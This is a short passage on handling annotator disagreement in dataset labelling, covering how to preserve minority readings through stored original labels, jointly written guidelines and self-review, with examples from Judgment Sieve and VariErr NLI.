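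Developers can reduce the risk by recording each annotator's own preference before introducing the rule, at least for a sample, and by storing the original labels. Annotators can also help write the rule. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), people who disagreed about a case explained their criteria to one another and then proposed a guideline for similar cases. This lets annotators in the minority argue for their reading before the rule takes effect, though they may still give way to the majority.

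Annotators can also review their own labels before anyone else does. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and explained each label. They later judged whether their own and one another's explanations made sense. They found their own errors on 188 items and rejected peers' labels on 258, so at least 70 items had a label that peers rejected but no error that any annotator had admitted. Some of those labels were surely mistakes, but others may be legitimate minority readings, and a majority vote would discard both.
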